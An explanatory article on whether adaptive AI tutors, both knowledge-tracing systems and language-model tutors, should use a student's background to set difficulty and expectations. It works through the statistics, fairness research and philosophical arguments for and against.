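# Should adaptive AI tutors infer a student's background when setting difficulty and expectations?

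## How an adaptive tutor decides how hard to make the work

An adaptive tutor is a computer program that teaches students one at a time and adjusts to each of them. Schools have used them for algebra since the 1990s. Many newer ones run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and converse with the student in ordinary language. Both kinds must decide how hard the next problem should be, how much help to give and how bluntly to point out a mistake. People disagree about whether those decisions may depend on the student's background (race, sex, family income, first language, disability, type of school) or only on the work the student has done.

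Two ninth-graders are solving 3(2x + 4) − 2 = 16. Each correctly adds 2 to both sides to get 3(2x + 4) = 18. Each then expands the bracket as 6x + 4, forgetting to multiply the 4 by 3, and gets x = 7/3 instead of x = 1. Their work is identical, but someone has told the tutor that one of them comes from a low-income family. Should the tutor reply to that student any differently?

### Challenge, support, wording and tone

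An adaptive tutor can adjust at least four things. It can change the challenge, which is how demanding the task is, for example by choosing an equation with brackets on both sides or one with none. It can change the support, meaning hints, worked steps, translation and other help that leaves the goal of the task unchanged. It can change the wording by using shorter sentences and more common words. It can also change the tone. "You multiplied only the first term" and "Great effort, nearly there!" are both fair replies to a half-right answer, but only the first gives the student something to fix.

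A teacher's expectation is a belief about what a student can achieve. A program need not have beliefs in that sense, but it can still show low expectations by setting easier problems, giving hints before the student has had time to think, or simplifying its vocabulary for a student who never asked for it. Low expectations are hardest to notice in tone. A tutor might praise one student's work and leave out substantive criticism that it would have given another student for the same work. This is feedback withholding, and the student will probably just think the tutor is being friendly.

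Simpler wording is easy to confuse with an easier task. Suppose a problem reads: "A taxi firm levies a fixed charge of $4 in addition to $2 per kilometre travelled. The fare for a particular journey amounted to $18. Determine the distance." A plainer version is: "A taxi costs $4 plus $2 for each kilometre. One ride cost $18. How far was it?" The student still has to set up and solve 4 + 2x = 18. Removing the $4 charge would reduce the algebra to a single division, even if the wording stayed formal. Duan, Woodhead and colleagues (2026) rely on this distinction in *A Unified Response Framework for Questions and Tutoring Dialogues*, where they use a language model to rewrite questions that tutors asked mid-conversation. The rewrites have to add missing context while preserving the mathematical demand.

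Support more easily turns into lower challenge. "What is 3 times 4?" is a good hint for our two students, but it is also a much easier question than the equation. It remains support if the student then goes back and solves the equation. If the tutor accepts "12" and moves on, it has lowered the challenge, even if it calls the question a hint.

### Tutors with a learner model

In the older kind of tutor, a separate component called the learner model estimates what the student knows and updates that estimate after each answer. The classic design comes from a tutor for beginning programmers, described in *Knowledge Tracing in the ACT Programming Tutor*. It contained several hundred programming rules and kept a running probability that the student had learned each one. *Knowledge tracing* (Corbett and Anderson, 1994) introduced what became the standard version. This was later named Bayesian knowledge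 tracing, after Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence comes in.

The method treats a skill, say multiplying out a bracket, as something a student either has or lacks. Nobody can observe which, so the tutor works with a probability, p. Four numbers govern how p moves, and designers usually fit them to the records of past students:

- the prior, or starting estimate: the chance that a student has the skill before the tutor has seen any work
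- learn: the chance that a student who lacks the skill picks it up from one practice attempt
- guess: the chance of a right answer without the skill
- slip: the chance of a wrong answer despite having it

After a right answer the tutor replaces p with

p′ = p(1 − slip) / (p(1 − slip) + (1 − p) × guess)

and after a wrong answer with

p′ = p × slip / (p × slip + (1 − p)(1 − guess)).

Either way it then allows for what the student may have learned from the attempt:

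new p = p′ + (1 − p′) × learn.

Badrinath, Wang and Pardos (2021), in *pyBKT*, a paper on a software library for such models, give typical values for algebra skills: a prior of 0.08, learn 0.3, guess 0.15 and slip 0.05. Suppose a student gets the first problem right. Students who have the skill and do not slip make up 0.08 × 0.95 = 0.076 of all students; those who lack it and guess correctly make up 0.92 × 0.15 = 0.138. The probability that this student has the skill is therefore 0.076 / 0.214, or about 0.36. The learning step raises it to 0.355 + 0.645 × 0.3, which is about 0.55. A wrong answer would have cut the estimate from 0.08 to 0.005, after which the learning step would have lifted it to 0.30. (It looks odd that failure should leave the estimate higher than it started, but the model assumes that practice teaches three in ten of those who lack the skill, whatever they answered.)

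A common rule, which Badrinath and colleagues also use, treats a skill as mastered once p reaches 0.95, and the tutor then moves on. With these values, three right answers in a row raise p to 0.55, 0.92 and then 0.99. If a student gets the first problem wrong and the next two right, p goes to 0.30, 0.81 and then 0.98, so that student also moves on after the third problem.

None of this uses information about who the student is. The standard model, as *Learning meets Assessment* (2018) points out, uses only performance data and has no parameters specific to a particular student, so our two ninth-graders would get the same next problem. Some variants tailor the numbers to individuals. One that Badrinath and colleagues tested sets a high starting estimate (0.90) for students who get the first problem right and a low one (0.15) for the rest, which still relies on the student's work. But a designer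 could also set the starting estimate from family income, and the calculation would work the same way.

Knowledge tracing also scores a half-right answer as wrong, unless the tutor breaks the problem into steps and tracks a skill for each, as some algebra tutors do. It needs a fair amount of evidence too. In simulations built to be as unfavourable as possible, Badrinath and colleagues found that its mastery judgements stopped getting more accurate only at around 15 answers per skill. In some subjects, right-or-wrong scoring hardly works. Chung, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* that students of Python rarely produce a working program on the first try, often because of a typing error, so knowledge tracing would estimate that they never learn anything.

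### Tutors built on a language model

A language-model tutor can work without this apparatus. Its developer writes a prompt, a set of standing instructions in plain English, and the level of the teaching depends on that prompt and the conversation so far. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) explained that ChatGPT's study mode, a well-known example, ran on custom instructions and used questions about skill level, along with memory of previous chats, to set the level of its lessons. For *OpenAI*, a blog note on the launch, the software developer Willison (2025) got ChatGPT to print the instructions. They told the model to ask for the user's goals or grade level and, if the user didn't answer, to give explanations that a 10th-grader could follow, which in effect made 10th grade the starting estimate.

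Researchers' own systems are similar. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) reviewed 88 studies of language-model tutoring in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* and found an explicit model of the learner's state in 20. In 14, that state affected what the tutor did next.

A tutor may still adapt without an estimate. A language model that reads the two lines of algebra can pick out the dropped factor, which a tally of right and wrong answers cannot. But models may not make good use of what they read. In *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?*, Borchers and Shou (2025) took 75 moments from real algebra sessions and deleted one piece of information at a time from the prompt: the student's correct steps, the wrong steps, the skills involved, the hints on display or the suggested next step. They then tested whether the advice changed by more than chance. Across three models from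 2024, it did so in only one of fifteen comparisons, when the wrong steps were removed from Llama3-70B's prompt. Even that result is shaky, because at the usual 5% threshold chance alone would produce about one in fifteen. Models have improved enormously since, so the finding may no longer hold in detail.

In *Problems With Large Language Models for Learner Modelling*, Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested how well a language model can predict whether a student will get the next step right. They compared a widely used model with deep knowledge tracing, a neural-network descendant of the method above. The specialised network scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. The language model scored about 6% lower even after extra training on the task, and its errors were larger early in a student's sequence. Those early errors matter here because a tutor has the least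 evidence during the first few answers, when it would be most tempting to use a fact about the student's background.

Language models can also misjudge how hard a problem is, which is a separate skill from judging the student. *Student Use of LLMs and the Limits of AI-Generated Question Difficulty* (2026) reports on ten weeks of data-science courses in which a model wrote practice questions and labelled their difficulty. The labels followed the format of the question rather than how hard students found it. One remedy is to put explicit difficulty estimates back into the conversation. *Interpretable Difficulty-Aware Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues* (2026) has a model choose between "hard" and "easy" for each task a tutor poses, and turns the strength of its preference into a number. Duan and colleagues place ordinary problems and the small questions inside a tutoring chat on one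 scale of difficulty, which the system learns from students' actual answers. On records from two learning platforms, Eedi and Khan Academy, this predicted students' answers better than the established methods they tried. Such a system would count both the half-right equation and the reply to "What is 3 times 4?" as evidence.

### How hard is hard enough

Even with a good estimate of what a student knows, a tutor must still decide how hard the work should be. Two ideas from psychology dominate discussion of this choice. The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky described a zone of proximal development, the tasks that a learner cannot yet manage alone but can manage with help from someone more capable. On this account, teaching should stay within that zone. The American psychologist Robert Bjork coined the term desirable difficulty for conditions that make practice slower and more error-prone but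 make the learning last, such as spacing sessions out or recalling a method from memory instead of rereading it. The difficulty stops being desirable when the learner lacks the knowledge to meet it.

Students learn less when work is too easy because they spend the time repeating what they have already mastered. When it is too hard, they fail without being able to tell why, get little from the correction and may give up. Some field evidence suggests that the fit matters. In a randomised trial in Taipei high schools, Chung and colleagues raised final exam scores by 0.15 standard deviations when they adapted the difficulty of practice problems to each student. Neither Vygotsky nor Bjork specifies a target success rate, so a tutor's designers have to choose one.

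Item response theory, the statistics behind most standardised tests, shows how a target becomes a choice of problem. In its simplest form, the one Duan and colleagues use, a student's ability a and a problem's difficulty b sit on the same scale, and

chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

When a student's ability equals a problem's difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. It rises to 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty, and to 88% when it is two units above. Suppose a tutor aims for 73% but estimates a student's ability one unit too low. It will choose problems two units below the student's ability, and the student will get 88% of them right. If the estimate is one unit too high, the student will get only half of them right and will very likely protest. A student who is underestimated sees mostly correct answers and has less reason to complain. Those correct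 answers are also weak evidence, because in this model the information in an answer is proportional to the chance of success times the chance of failure, which is 0.25 when the chance of success is 50% and about 0.10 when it is 88%. The tutor will therefore correct an estimate that is too low more slowly than one that is too high, and fewer people will notice the error in the meantime. Calibrated challenge means work on which students' actual chance of success matches the intended one, equally well for every group.

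### How background reaches the tutor

An adaptive tutor can get information about a student's background from what the student volunteers, school records, the student's answers to the tutor's questions, or the model's inferences.

A student may mention that English is a second language, and a tutor that remembers past chats can still use in March what the student said in September. A school that connects the tutor to its database may pass on a disability plan or eligibility for free lunches along with the name and grade, and the student may never learn of it. Asking the student is the most open method. Study mode was instructed to ask for grade level, and Chung and colleagues set their starting estimates partly from a survey that students filled in before the course. The same survey could include a question about first language or parents' jobs.

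OpenAI already guesses its users' ages. *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists among the signals how long an account has existed and at what times of day its owner is active. Under *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (August 2026), such an estimate is enough to move a user into the teenage version of the product. Age is not background in the sense used here, but the comparison is useful because an adult whom the system takes for a child can correct the mistake with a selfie, whereas a student whom a tutor has silently assumed to be poor has no such remedy. A language model can also guess without a purpose-built system. A name, a dialect phrase or a postcode can serve as a proxy, a piece of information that stands in for a trait because the two tend to go together. For this reason, *EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026), an audit of language-model tutors, tests names alone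 as well as outright statements of background.

A tutor built on a learner model uses a student's background only if a designer adds it, most naturally to the starting estimate, where anyone with access to the code can find it. In a language-model tutor, by contrast, every word of the prompt can influence every word of the reply. A line about family income may change the difficulty, support, wording and tone all at once, without anyone having decided that it should.

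Some people would let a tutor use a student's background wherever it makes the teaching fit the student better. They argue that ignoring true and useful information helps nobody. Others would have the tutor judge only the student's work, because what is true of a group on average may be false of a particular student. Still others would hold every student to the same high standard and use background only to decide how to help each one reach it.

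## The case for letting a tutor use background

When a student first logs in, the tutor has to choose a problem before it has any of the student's work. Engineers call this the cold-start problem. The case for using background is easiest to make here because the tutor has to guess. Without information about the student, it will usually assume an average one, a guess that suits students who resemble its past users better than those who do not. Proponents argue that the tutor should therefore use whatever makes the guess more accurate, including family income or first language if they help.

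### A better first guess

Suppose a tutor serves two groups of equal size. On the ability scale of item response theory, one group averages 0.3 and the other −0.3, and each has a standard deviation of 1. A tutor that starts every student at 0 has an average squared error of 1.09, of which 1.00 comes from differences within the groups and 0.09 from the gap between them. Starting each student at their group's average reduces the error to 1.00.

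Using background also makes the tutor fairer. If the tutor starts everybody at 0 and aims for a 73% success rate, a typical member of the higher group has a 79% chance of solving the first problem, and a typical member of the lower group has a 67% chance. Separate starting estimates bring both to 73%. On this view, a tutor that ignores background treats students unequally because it gives the less prepared group work that is too hard.

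The gain in accuracy can be much larger with richer information. In *Integrating Machine Learning into Item Response Theory*, Pliakos, Joo and colleagues estimated the ability of 2,044 students from their answers to a 20-question university statistics exam. They then trained a program to predict those estimates from 23 facts about the students, such as home language, socioeconomic status, dyslexia and the number of books at home, and tested it on students left out of the training data. Assuming every student had average ability gave a mean squared error of 0.767. The program's predictions cut this to 0.450, so the typical error fell from about 0.88 units of ability to 0.67. Among 229 students using an online statistics course, the mean squared error fell from 0.335 to 0.243.

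It is unclear how much of this improvement came from background. The 23 facts also included weekly hours of maths and how good the students thought they were at it, and the error figures do not show which facts reduced the error. For the online course, gender was the only clear background item; the others included degree programme and earlier statistics courses. Both results are good evidence for asking new students what they have studied, but much weaker evidence for asking what their parents earn. The same is true of Van den Noortgate's (2019) simulation in *An explanatory item response theory method for alleviating the cold-start problem*, where starting estimates based on both background and past learning substantially reduced the error.

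Economists would call a starting estimate based on family income statistical discrimination. The term means using a group's average to judge one of its members when information about that person is incomplete. It requires no dislike of the group, unlike what economists call taste-based discrimination. An employer who prefers men for a job because women have, on average, left it sooner may have the figures right and wish women well. (US law forbids the practice all the same.) Edmund Phelps, one of the economists who developed the idea in the early 1970s, modelled the judgement as a weighted average. For a tutor it would be

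estimate = w × (ability shown in the work) + (1 − w) × (average ability of the group).

The weight w reflects how reliable the evidence from the student's work is. It is 0 before the first answer and approaches 1 as answers accumulate. While w is below 1, two ninth-graders who make the same bracket mistake will have different estimates if their groups have different averages. Defenders accept this because the difference is right on average and shrinks as fast as w rises. They can also cite the psychologist Lee Jussim, who argues that teachers' beliefs about their students are mostly accurate.

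A smaller average error can still leave many students worse off. In the two-group example, the common starting estimate of 0 would have been more accurate for the 44% of the lower group with an ability above −0.15. These are the group's stronger students, and a tutor is slow to discover that it has underestimated someone.

### The same answer can mean different things

The weight w need not be the same for everyone. A wrong answer to a wordy problem is good evidence about a student's algebra only if the student reads English easily. Knowledge tracing represents this with the slip rate, the probability that a student who has the skill still answers wrong. Suppose a tutor estimates a 50% chance that a student can expand brackets, and the student gets the problem wrong. With a slip rate of 0.05 and a guess rate of 0.15, the estimate drops to 0.06. For a student who is still learning English,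 the slip rate might be 0.40, and the same wrong answer should lower the estimate only to 0.32. (The 0.40 is invented, but the direction is hard to dispute.) A tutor that ignores language has to use one slip rate for both students, so it will underrate the second student's algebra and set easier equations because of a reading difficulty. Pauses are ambiguous too, since a student who hasn't typed for forty seconds may be stuck or may be translating the problem.

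The computer scientists Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, put this kind of argument in a general form. They start from the principle that people who are similar with respect to a task should receive similar treatment. To apply it, someone must supply a measure d(x, y) of how different two people x and y are for the purposes of the task, from 0 to 1. A decision procedure M gives each person a set of probabilities over the possible outcomes, and it is fair if

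D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where D is the distance between the two sets of probabilities. If two students are 0.1 apart in their readiness for equations with brackets on both sides, their chances of getting such an equation may differ by at most ten percentage points.

The "awareness" in the title refers to awareness of this measure, not of race as such, but getting the measure right may require knowing a person's group. Dwork and colleagues imagine a minority whose most talented students go into science and engineering and whose less talented ones go into finance, while the reverse is true in the rest of the population. An organisation that looks for talent in economics may then pick the wrong members of the minority because it ignores who belongs to that group, even if it picks the same proportion of each group.

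Dwork and colleagues' condition also restricts what a tutor may do with background. The tutor must treat two students alike if they have made the same mistake, unless somebody can show that family income changes what they need next. They concede that justifying the measure of how similar two people are is one of the hardest parts of their approach.

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, tested how knowing applicants' race could affect college admissions. Their sample was 4,274 white and 469 black students who had attended a four-year college, drawn from a national survey that followed American eighth-graders from 1988 to 2000. They used the students' high-school results to predict who would have a college grade average below 2.75 (roughly a B minus), once with race among the inputs and once without. They then simulated a college that wanted to admit more black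 students without admitting more students with low grades. When 14% of the class could fall below 2.75, the admitted class was 7% black if the prediction left out race and 19% black if it included race. A compromise that first removed the average differences between the groups from the high-school data reached 11%.

The improvement came from ranking the black applicants more accurately. High-school results predicted college success differently for the two groups, and the race-blind prediction placed some black applicants among the riskiest when they belonged among the safest. Adding the same number of points to every black applicant's score would have changed nothing, because the simulated college ranked black and white applicants separately. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that blinding an algorithm to race may do harm. They think a concern for fairness should change how a college uses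 a prediction, for example by setting different cut-offs, but not how it makes the prediction.

A college, however, has a limited number of places and decides on each applicant once, using only the records it already has. A tutor can gather more evidence by setting another problem a minute later, and it has no reason to limit how many students get hard problems.

This argument is also in tension with the one about first guesses. Suppose two students score 60% on a test, one after a year of private lessons and the other after a year of substitute teachers. Phelps's weighted average gives the second student the lower estimate if students at such schools score lower on average. Many people would instead conclude that the second student has more ability. Dwork and colleagues describe a similar idea as one philosophy behind affirmative action. On this view, the strongest members of a disadvantaged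 group should count as similar to the strongest members of other groups, because unequal access to resources may have kept those in the disadvantaged group from developing their potential. So two people who both want the tutor to use background may disagree about whether the second student's next problem should be easier or harder.

### The charge of colour-blindness

Some writers go further and argue that leaving race out is itself a racist choice. The sociologist Eduardo Bonilla-Silva uses the term colour-blind racism for ways of justifying racial inequality without appealing to race, such as invoking equal opportunity where opportunities are unequal. In *Using Demographic Data as Predictor Variables*, Baker, Esbenshade and colleagues apply the idea to programs that predict which students will drop out, although they oppose using race as an input. If a school punishes black students more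 harshly for the same behaviour, a prediction based on suspensions makes their higher risk look like a result of their conduct and leaves out the school's part in it. Baker and colleagues quote a 2021 paper by Yu and colleagues, who favoured including demographic data in dropout predictions even though it had not significantly improved accuracy. Likewise, "has not mastered fractions" in a tutor's records looks like a fact about the student, even if nobody at the school ever taught fractions properly.

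Education researchers commonly use demographic data as an input. Baker and colleagues cite a review which found that about half of the educational data mining papers that analyse such data use it to make predictions. The practice also has advocates outside universities. In *Race Aware Algorithms*, a report for the Greenlining Institute, a Californian racial-justice organisation, Lee (2023) argues for a race-aware policy framework.

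In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) similarly criticise the tests that developers use to check language models for bias. They classified 32 of 37 such tests as built on the assumption that a fair model treats all groups alike. Yet a shop in the United States that bans headwear may have to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap, and a model that treats the two alike gets the law wrong. The researchers wrote 16,000 questions to test whether a model distinguishes between groups when it should and avoids doing so when it should not. Across ten models, they found that existing methods of reducing bias can make a model worse at recognising real differences. None of the questions concerns teaching, so a supporter of race-aware tutoring would still have to show that race should affect the choice of an equation for a student, as religion affects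 the headwear rule, even though it should not affect the approval of a loan.

Baker and colleagues answer the charge of colour-blindness by noting that predictions based on race can just as easily encourage teachers to blame a group's culture. A developer can also keep race out of the tutor's decisions but use it afterwards to check whether the tutor works equally well for every group.

### Different needs

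The argument from need rests on a student's own circumstances, not on group averages. Dyslexia slows a student's reading regardless of how well dyslexic students as a group do in algebra. A deaf student cannot use a spoken hint. A student who missed two years of school during a war may never have been taught fractions. If so, "Can you spot your mistake?" is a useless prompt, and a worked example would be much better. A tutor that ignores these facts fails the student, even if it ignores them for everyone.

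Help designed for a particular group can work. Baker and colleagues mention services that American schools have run for homeless students since the late 1980s, and research in which targeted support increased graduation rates among Black male students. In both cases the schools gave students more help to reach the usual goal instead of setting an easier one.

But a label may be a poor guide to what a student needs. Someone who speaks Vietnamese at home may read English perfectly. Baker and colleagues distinguish home language, which a school cannot change, from fluency in English, which it tries to improve, and point out that a graded measure of fluency would show progress that a yes-or-no label misses. The argument also fits some kinds of background better than others. Dyslexia is itself an obstacle to learning, unlike race or low income, though low income can lead to one, for instance if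 the student has no quiet place to work. A tutor can ask about the student's workspace without knowing what the parents earn. The argument does not justify guessing either, because a tutor that infers dyslexia from a few misspellings may offer help that the student does not need.

### From a better guess to easier work

A tutor can use background to make a first guess that later answers can overturn, or to choose a more suitable form of support. That is different from giving a group easier work because of who its members are, even when their answers are good. None of the researchers discussed here defends this second practice. Pliakos and colleagues want the tutor to revise its prediction as answers come in, and Kleinberg and colleagues use race to find strong black applicants whom a race-blind prediction would miss. Even Baker and colleagues think it may do little harm for a tutor to use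 background when it recommends maths problems with different cover stories, because the student still chooses and a poor choice matters little. They worry, though, that such recommendations could come to reinforce stereotypes.

A first guess based on background can still lead to easier work. Suppose two students both have an ability of 0.3, but one comes from the group that averages 0.3 and the other from the group that averages −0.3. If a tutor aims for a 73% success rate and starts from the group averages, the student from the higher group will have a 73% chance of solving the first problem. The student from the lower group will get an easier problem, with an 83% chance of success. This difference comes from the same separate starting estimates that made the two groups' typical success rates equal.

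In a tutor with a learner model, that gap shrinks as the student answers more problems, because the calculation gives the answers more and more weight. In a language-model tutor without a learner model, a line about a low-income family is still in the prompt at the fiftieth problem, and nothing forces the language model to discount it. By then the cold-start argument no longer applies, because the tutor has plenty of the student's work to go on, but the student's background may still affect which problems it sets.

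## The case for judging only the student's work

The simplest way to stop a line about family income from affecting the fiftieth problem is to leave it out of the prompt. Some people would keep background out of the first problem too, and set difficulty only by what the student has shown in their work. The two ninth-graders who forgot to multiply the 4 by 3 would then get the same correction and the same next equation, whatever their parents earn.

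A tutor that judges only the student's work chooses the same problem for any two students with the same record of work, whatever their backgrounds. A language model's replies vary from one run to the next, so a tutor that uses one must choose each problem with the same probability for both students. Baker and colleagues describe this condition by its usual name, a ban on disparate treatment. Anyone can test whether a tutor meets it by changing the description of the student and leaving the work the same.

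### Arguments from dropout prediction

Baker and colleagues write about programs that predict whether a student will drop out of school or college, usually so that staff can step in. A tutor makes much smaller decisions, but far more often and usually without a teacher watching. Baker and colleagues' arguments against using background may therefore apply only in part to tutors.

Baker and colleagues argue first that a school cannot act on a student's background. A school can phone home if a program flags a student for frequent absences, but it usually cannot provide housing if the program flags the student as homeless. Flagging homelessness may also hide the absences it leads to, because a program that already accounts for homelessness may give absences less weight. Baker and colleagues also warn of "demographic destiny". When a school helps a student, attendance and grades may improve but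 the student's race stays the same, so a program that relies on race will keep predicting failure.

Much of this applies to a tutor. It can see from two lines of algebra that a student multiplied only the first term in the bracket, but it can't learn that from knowing the student is low-income. Whether background becomes destiny depends on how the designer uses the information. If background affects only the starting estimate, the student's answers will soon outweigh it. But if the designer permanently subtracts 0.6 from an otherwise accurate estimate of every low-income student's ability, a tutor aiming for a 73% success rate will give those students problems that they get right 83% of the time, however many they have already solved.

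The second argument is that using background can perpetuate past inequality, because programs learn from records that reflect it. Baker and colleagues describe a 2013 paper in which Wolff and colleagues predicted course grades more accurately by adding an unnamed demographic variable, which they revealed at the conference to be race. Among students with identical assignment grades and participation, those from historically disadvantaged groups tended to get lower course grades. Baker and colleagues consider this a clear case of a program learning the instructors' bias, although a final exam might also explain part of the gap. If the instructors were biased, showing them the predictions could reinforce that bias. Using background can also harm students from advantaged groups, since a program may rate a failing wealthy student as low-risk, leaving the student without help.

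Algebra tutors are less exposed to this problem, because x = 1 is the right answer no matter who types it. A language model that grades essays, or that learned to teach by imitating human tutors, lacks this protection. Any tutor can also create biased records of its own. If it starts one group on easier equations, its records will show that group succeeding at easy work and rarely attempting anything hard, and a later version trained on those records may learn that easy work suits the group. Baker and colleagues describe a similar loop in programs that recommend activities, where students seldom pick what the program ranks low, so a slight initial difference between groups grows.

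Third, they argue that the categories are crude. In Britain, "Asian" covers people with roots in China, India and Pakistan. In Seattle, nearly 40% of the students whom schools record as black speak a language other than English at home. Two of Baker's children are a quarter Spanish, but people tell them they are not Hispanic because their mother was born in Brazil. A program that relies on such labels will judge unusual members of a group to be closer to the group's average than they are.

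This argument applies to tutors almost unchanged. In the earlier example of two groups whose average abilities were 0.3 and −0.3, differences within the groups made up 1.00 of the 1.09 units of variance, so even a perfectly accurate group label does little to predict a particular student's ability. A learner model's own categories are crude too, since "can expand brackets" covers both easy and hard brackets. But the tutor can correct a mistake about brackets, unlike a misleading label, using the student's next answer.

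Baker and colleagues find mixed evidence that background data improves predictions, and conclude that schools should generally use it to check a program rather than as an input. For example, an auditor could collect all the problems for which a tutor predicted a 73% success rate and check whether students in each group solved about 73% of them. Hinsch, in *Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, similarly proposes equal predictive values across groups as the test of whether a procedure is non-discriminatory. Someone has to hold the background data for this check, but the tutor doesn't need access to it.

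The exception they make for recommending cover stories does not clearly extend to the choice of difficulty. One easier equation matters very little, but a student may get hundreds of them in a year, does not choose them, and probably never learns that the tutor made them easier.

### Treating a student as an individual

A student who found out about those equations might object even if the tutor's guesses were right on average. *Differences That Make a Difference* attributes the same complaint, "Don't judge me by my group!", to an ambitious young woman whom an employer might pass over because other women have left their jobs to raise children.

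This rules out too much if it means that nobody may ever draw a conclusion from a person's group. In *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, Beeghly (2018) imagines a five-year-old who gets lost in a grocery store and assumes that someone in uniform works there and will help. The child judges by apparent group membership and does nothing wrong.

Philosophers have therefore looked for a narrower duty. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, whose definition Beeghly quotes, holds that we treat people as individuals when we consider all relevant information reasonably available to us, statistical or not. This definition counts against judging only the work, because a tutor that ignores family income when it helps to predict what a student can do is not treating the student as an individual.

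Eidelson, in *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, bases the duty to treat people as individuals on autonomy. People are individuals in the morally relevant sense because they make choices and partly shape their own lives. Anyone who judges them must give reasonable weight to evidence of those choices and allow that they may choose differently in future. An employer who rejects an applicant over an old conviction, despite obvious evidence of rehabilitation, fails to do this. But Eidelson thinks respect calls for more information about a person. A conclusion drawn from race is disrespectful when it takes the place of evidence about what the person has done.

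Suppose a tutor silently picks an easier equation for a student from a low-income family. Neither philosopher need object if the tutor has none of the student's work yet, but both should if the student has just solved five harder equations. Eidelson's reasoning is a little awkward here, because forgetting to multiply the 4 is hardly a choice about how to live. Spending an evening practising brackets is closer to such a choice, and a tutor that keeps the work easy regardless ignores that effort.

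Both philosophers require only that we use the information reasonably available to us. Beeghly points out that getting more can be risky. In 1965, managers at a Philadelphia lunch counter told staff not to serve troublemakers, which the staff took to mean anyone who looked gay. An employee who got to know such a customer might have lost their job. A tutor can learn more about a student in a minute by setting another equation, so there is little excuse for relying on a group average.

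Beeghly also argues that using all the available information does not guarantee decent treatment. A man raised in a sect that taught him to despise gay people may use everything he knows and still wrong those he judges. Similarly, a language model that has learned a falsehood about poor children could use every line of its prompt and still set an insulting problem. A program cannot owe anyone respect, so the duty falls on the people who build it or choose it for a school. The duty to treat students as individuals is therefore a strong reason to take their work seriously, but it does not rule out considering other information.

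### Whether an accurate guess can wrong someone

Some philosophers argue that a belief about a person can be morally wrong even when the statistics support it. In *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs*, Basu imagines a waiter, Spencer, who believes that a black diner will tip badly. Spencer claims to bear no ill will and cites studies showing that black diners tip less on average. Basu asks readers to grant that Spencer wrongs the diner, and argues that the belief itself must be part of the wrong. Spencer's actions cannot be the whole wrong, because we also care what people think of us. A security guard who believes that a shopper stole the purse she is carrying wrongs her even if he dislikes his employer too much to stop her. Basu also argues that the habits of mind that led to the belief cannot fully explain the wrong. Basu (2019), in *Radical moral encroachment*, adds that a belief needs more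 evidence to be justified when more is at stake morally.

*There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing* rejects this view. ("Doxastic" means "to do with belief".) Several things may have gone wrong in such cases, including what the believer goes on to do, but none of them shows that the belief itself wrongs anybody. Basu's argument also starts from the judgment that Spencer wrongs the diner, and Basu acknowledges that there is no puzzle for readers who don't share it. This dispute matters little for tutors, because a tutor acts on its estimate every time it picks a problem. Even someone who thinks that beliefs never wrong anyone can object when the tutor sets the easier equation.

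Bolinger's argument in *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations* does not depend on the claim that beliefs can wrong people. It starts from an incident in the historian John Hope Franklin's memoir. Franklin, the first black member of the Cosmos Club, was hosting a dinner there when a woman took him for an attendant and told him to fetch her coat. Nearly all the other black men there were attendants, so her guess may well have been a good bet. Bolinger objects that she took it for granted and stopped considering the alternative. Bolinger argues that, unless we have strong evidence about the particular case, we may take something for granted only if being certain of it would not change what we ought to do.

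Suppose statistics make it 80% likely that a student is not ready for equations with brackets on both sides. Giving an easier equation without checking is worth 1 if the student is not ready and 0 if the student is ready. A quick check followed by the right equation is worth 0.9 either way, because the check takes a little time. Skipping the check is worth only 0.8 on average, so the tutor should check first. If the tutor were certain that the student was not ready, it should skip the check, because the easier equation would be worth 1. Since certainty would change the decision, the tutor must not take it for granted that the student is not ready.

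Bolinger also argues that small risks accumulate when many people rely on the same visible trait. One mistake about Franklin is an insult, but repeated mistakes of that kind deny black people authority and opportunities. She compares this with a town where one company owns 90% of the buses. If courts went by market share, that company would pay for every unexplained crash, including those its rival caused. An eyewitness who is right 80% of the time is less reliable, but their mistakes do not all fall on one company. Likewise, even if a group average predicted a student's ability better than a single answer did, it would repeatedly underestimate the strong students in the weaker group. A popular tutor could repeat that mistake in thousands of schools.

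Bolinger does accept some guesses. A guest who wants a drink may assume that Franklin is an attendant and walk over to him, provided that the guest will see he has no nameplate and realize the mistake before speaking. A starting estimate based on a student's background might be acceptable on the same condition. But an easy first problem would rarely reveal that the tutor had underestimated a student, so the tutor would have to start with one hard enough for a strong student to show their ability.

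### Unequal schooling and hidden needs

Judging only the work is not neutral if past schooling was unequal. Eidelson gives the example of a graduate school that treats contact with faculty mentors as a sign of intellectual engagement. Professors are more likely to respond to white men who seek such contact, so the same record may reflect more initiative in a black applicant than in a white one. A maths score can mislead in the same way. Of the two students who scored 60%, one had private lessons and the other had a year of substitute teachers.

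Defenders can reply that choosing a student's next problem is different from awarding a prize. A graduate school tries to judge how much talent or effort lies behind a record, whereas a tutor mainly has to determine whether the student can expand a bracket. If nobody taught the student how, the remedy is to teach it. Baker and colleagues make a related distinction between a proxy and a mediating variable, which transmits the effect of background but also matters in its own right. Poverty may cause absences, for example, but absences can lead anyone to drop out. By contrast, a record of having received the surplus cheese that the US government once gave to poor families would predict dropout only because it identified who was poor.

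Knowledge of brackets is a mediating variable, because a student needs it to solve the next equation, whatever the reason they have or lack it. The student's dialect, type of device or hours online may only correlate with what the student can do, so a developer who wants to judge only the work has to decide which of the tutor's records count as work. Even a record of work may be unfair, for instance if wordy problems make a student who is still learning English look weak at algebra. The tutor can check by setting the same equation in symbols, which avoids using first language to set the difficulty, but the developer may need an audit by language group to notice the problem in the first place. A tutor that always starts from what students can do now may also never bring those whose schools taught them less up to the level of the rest.

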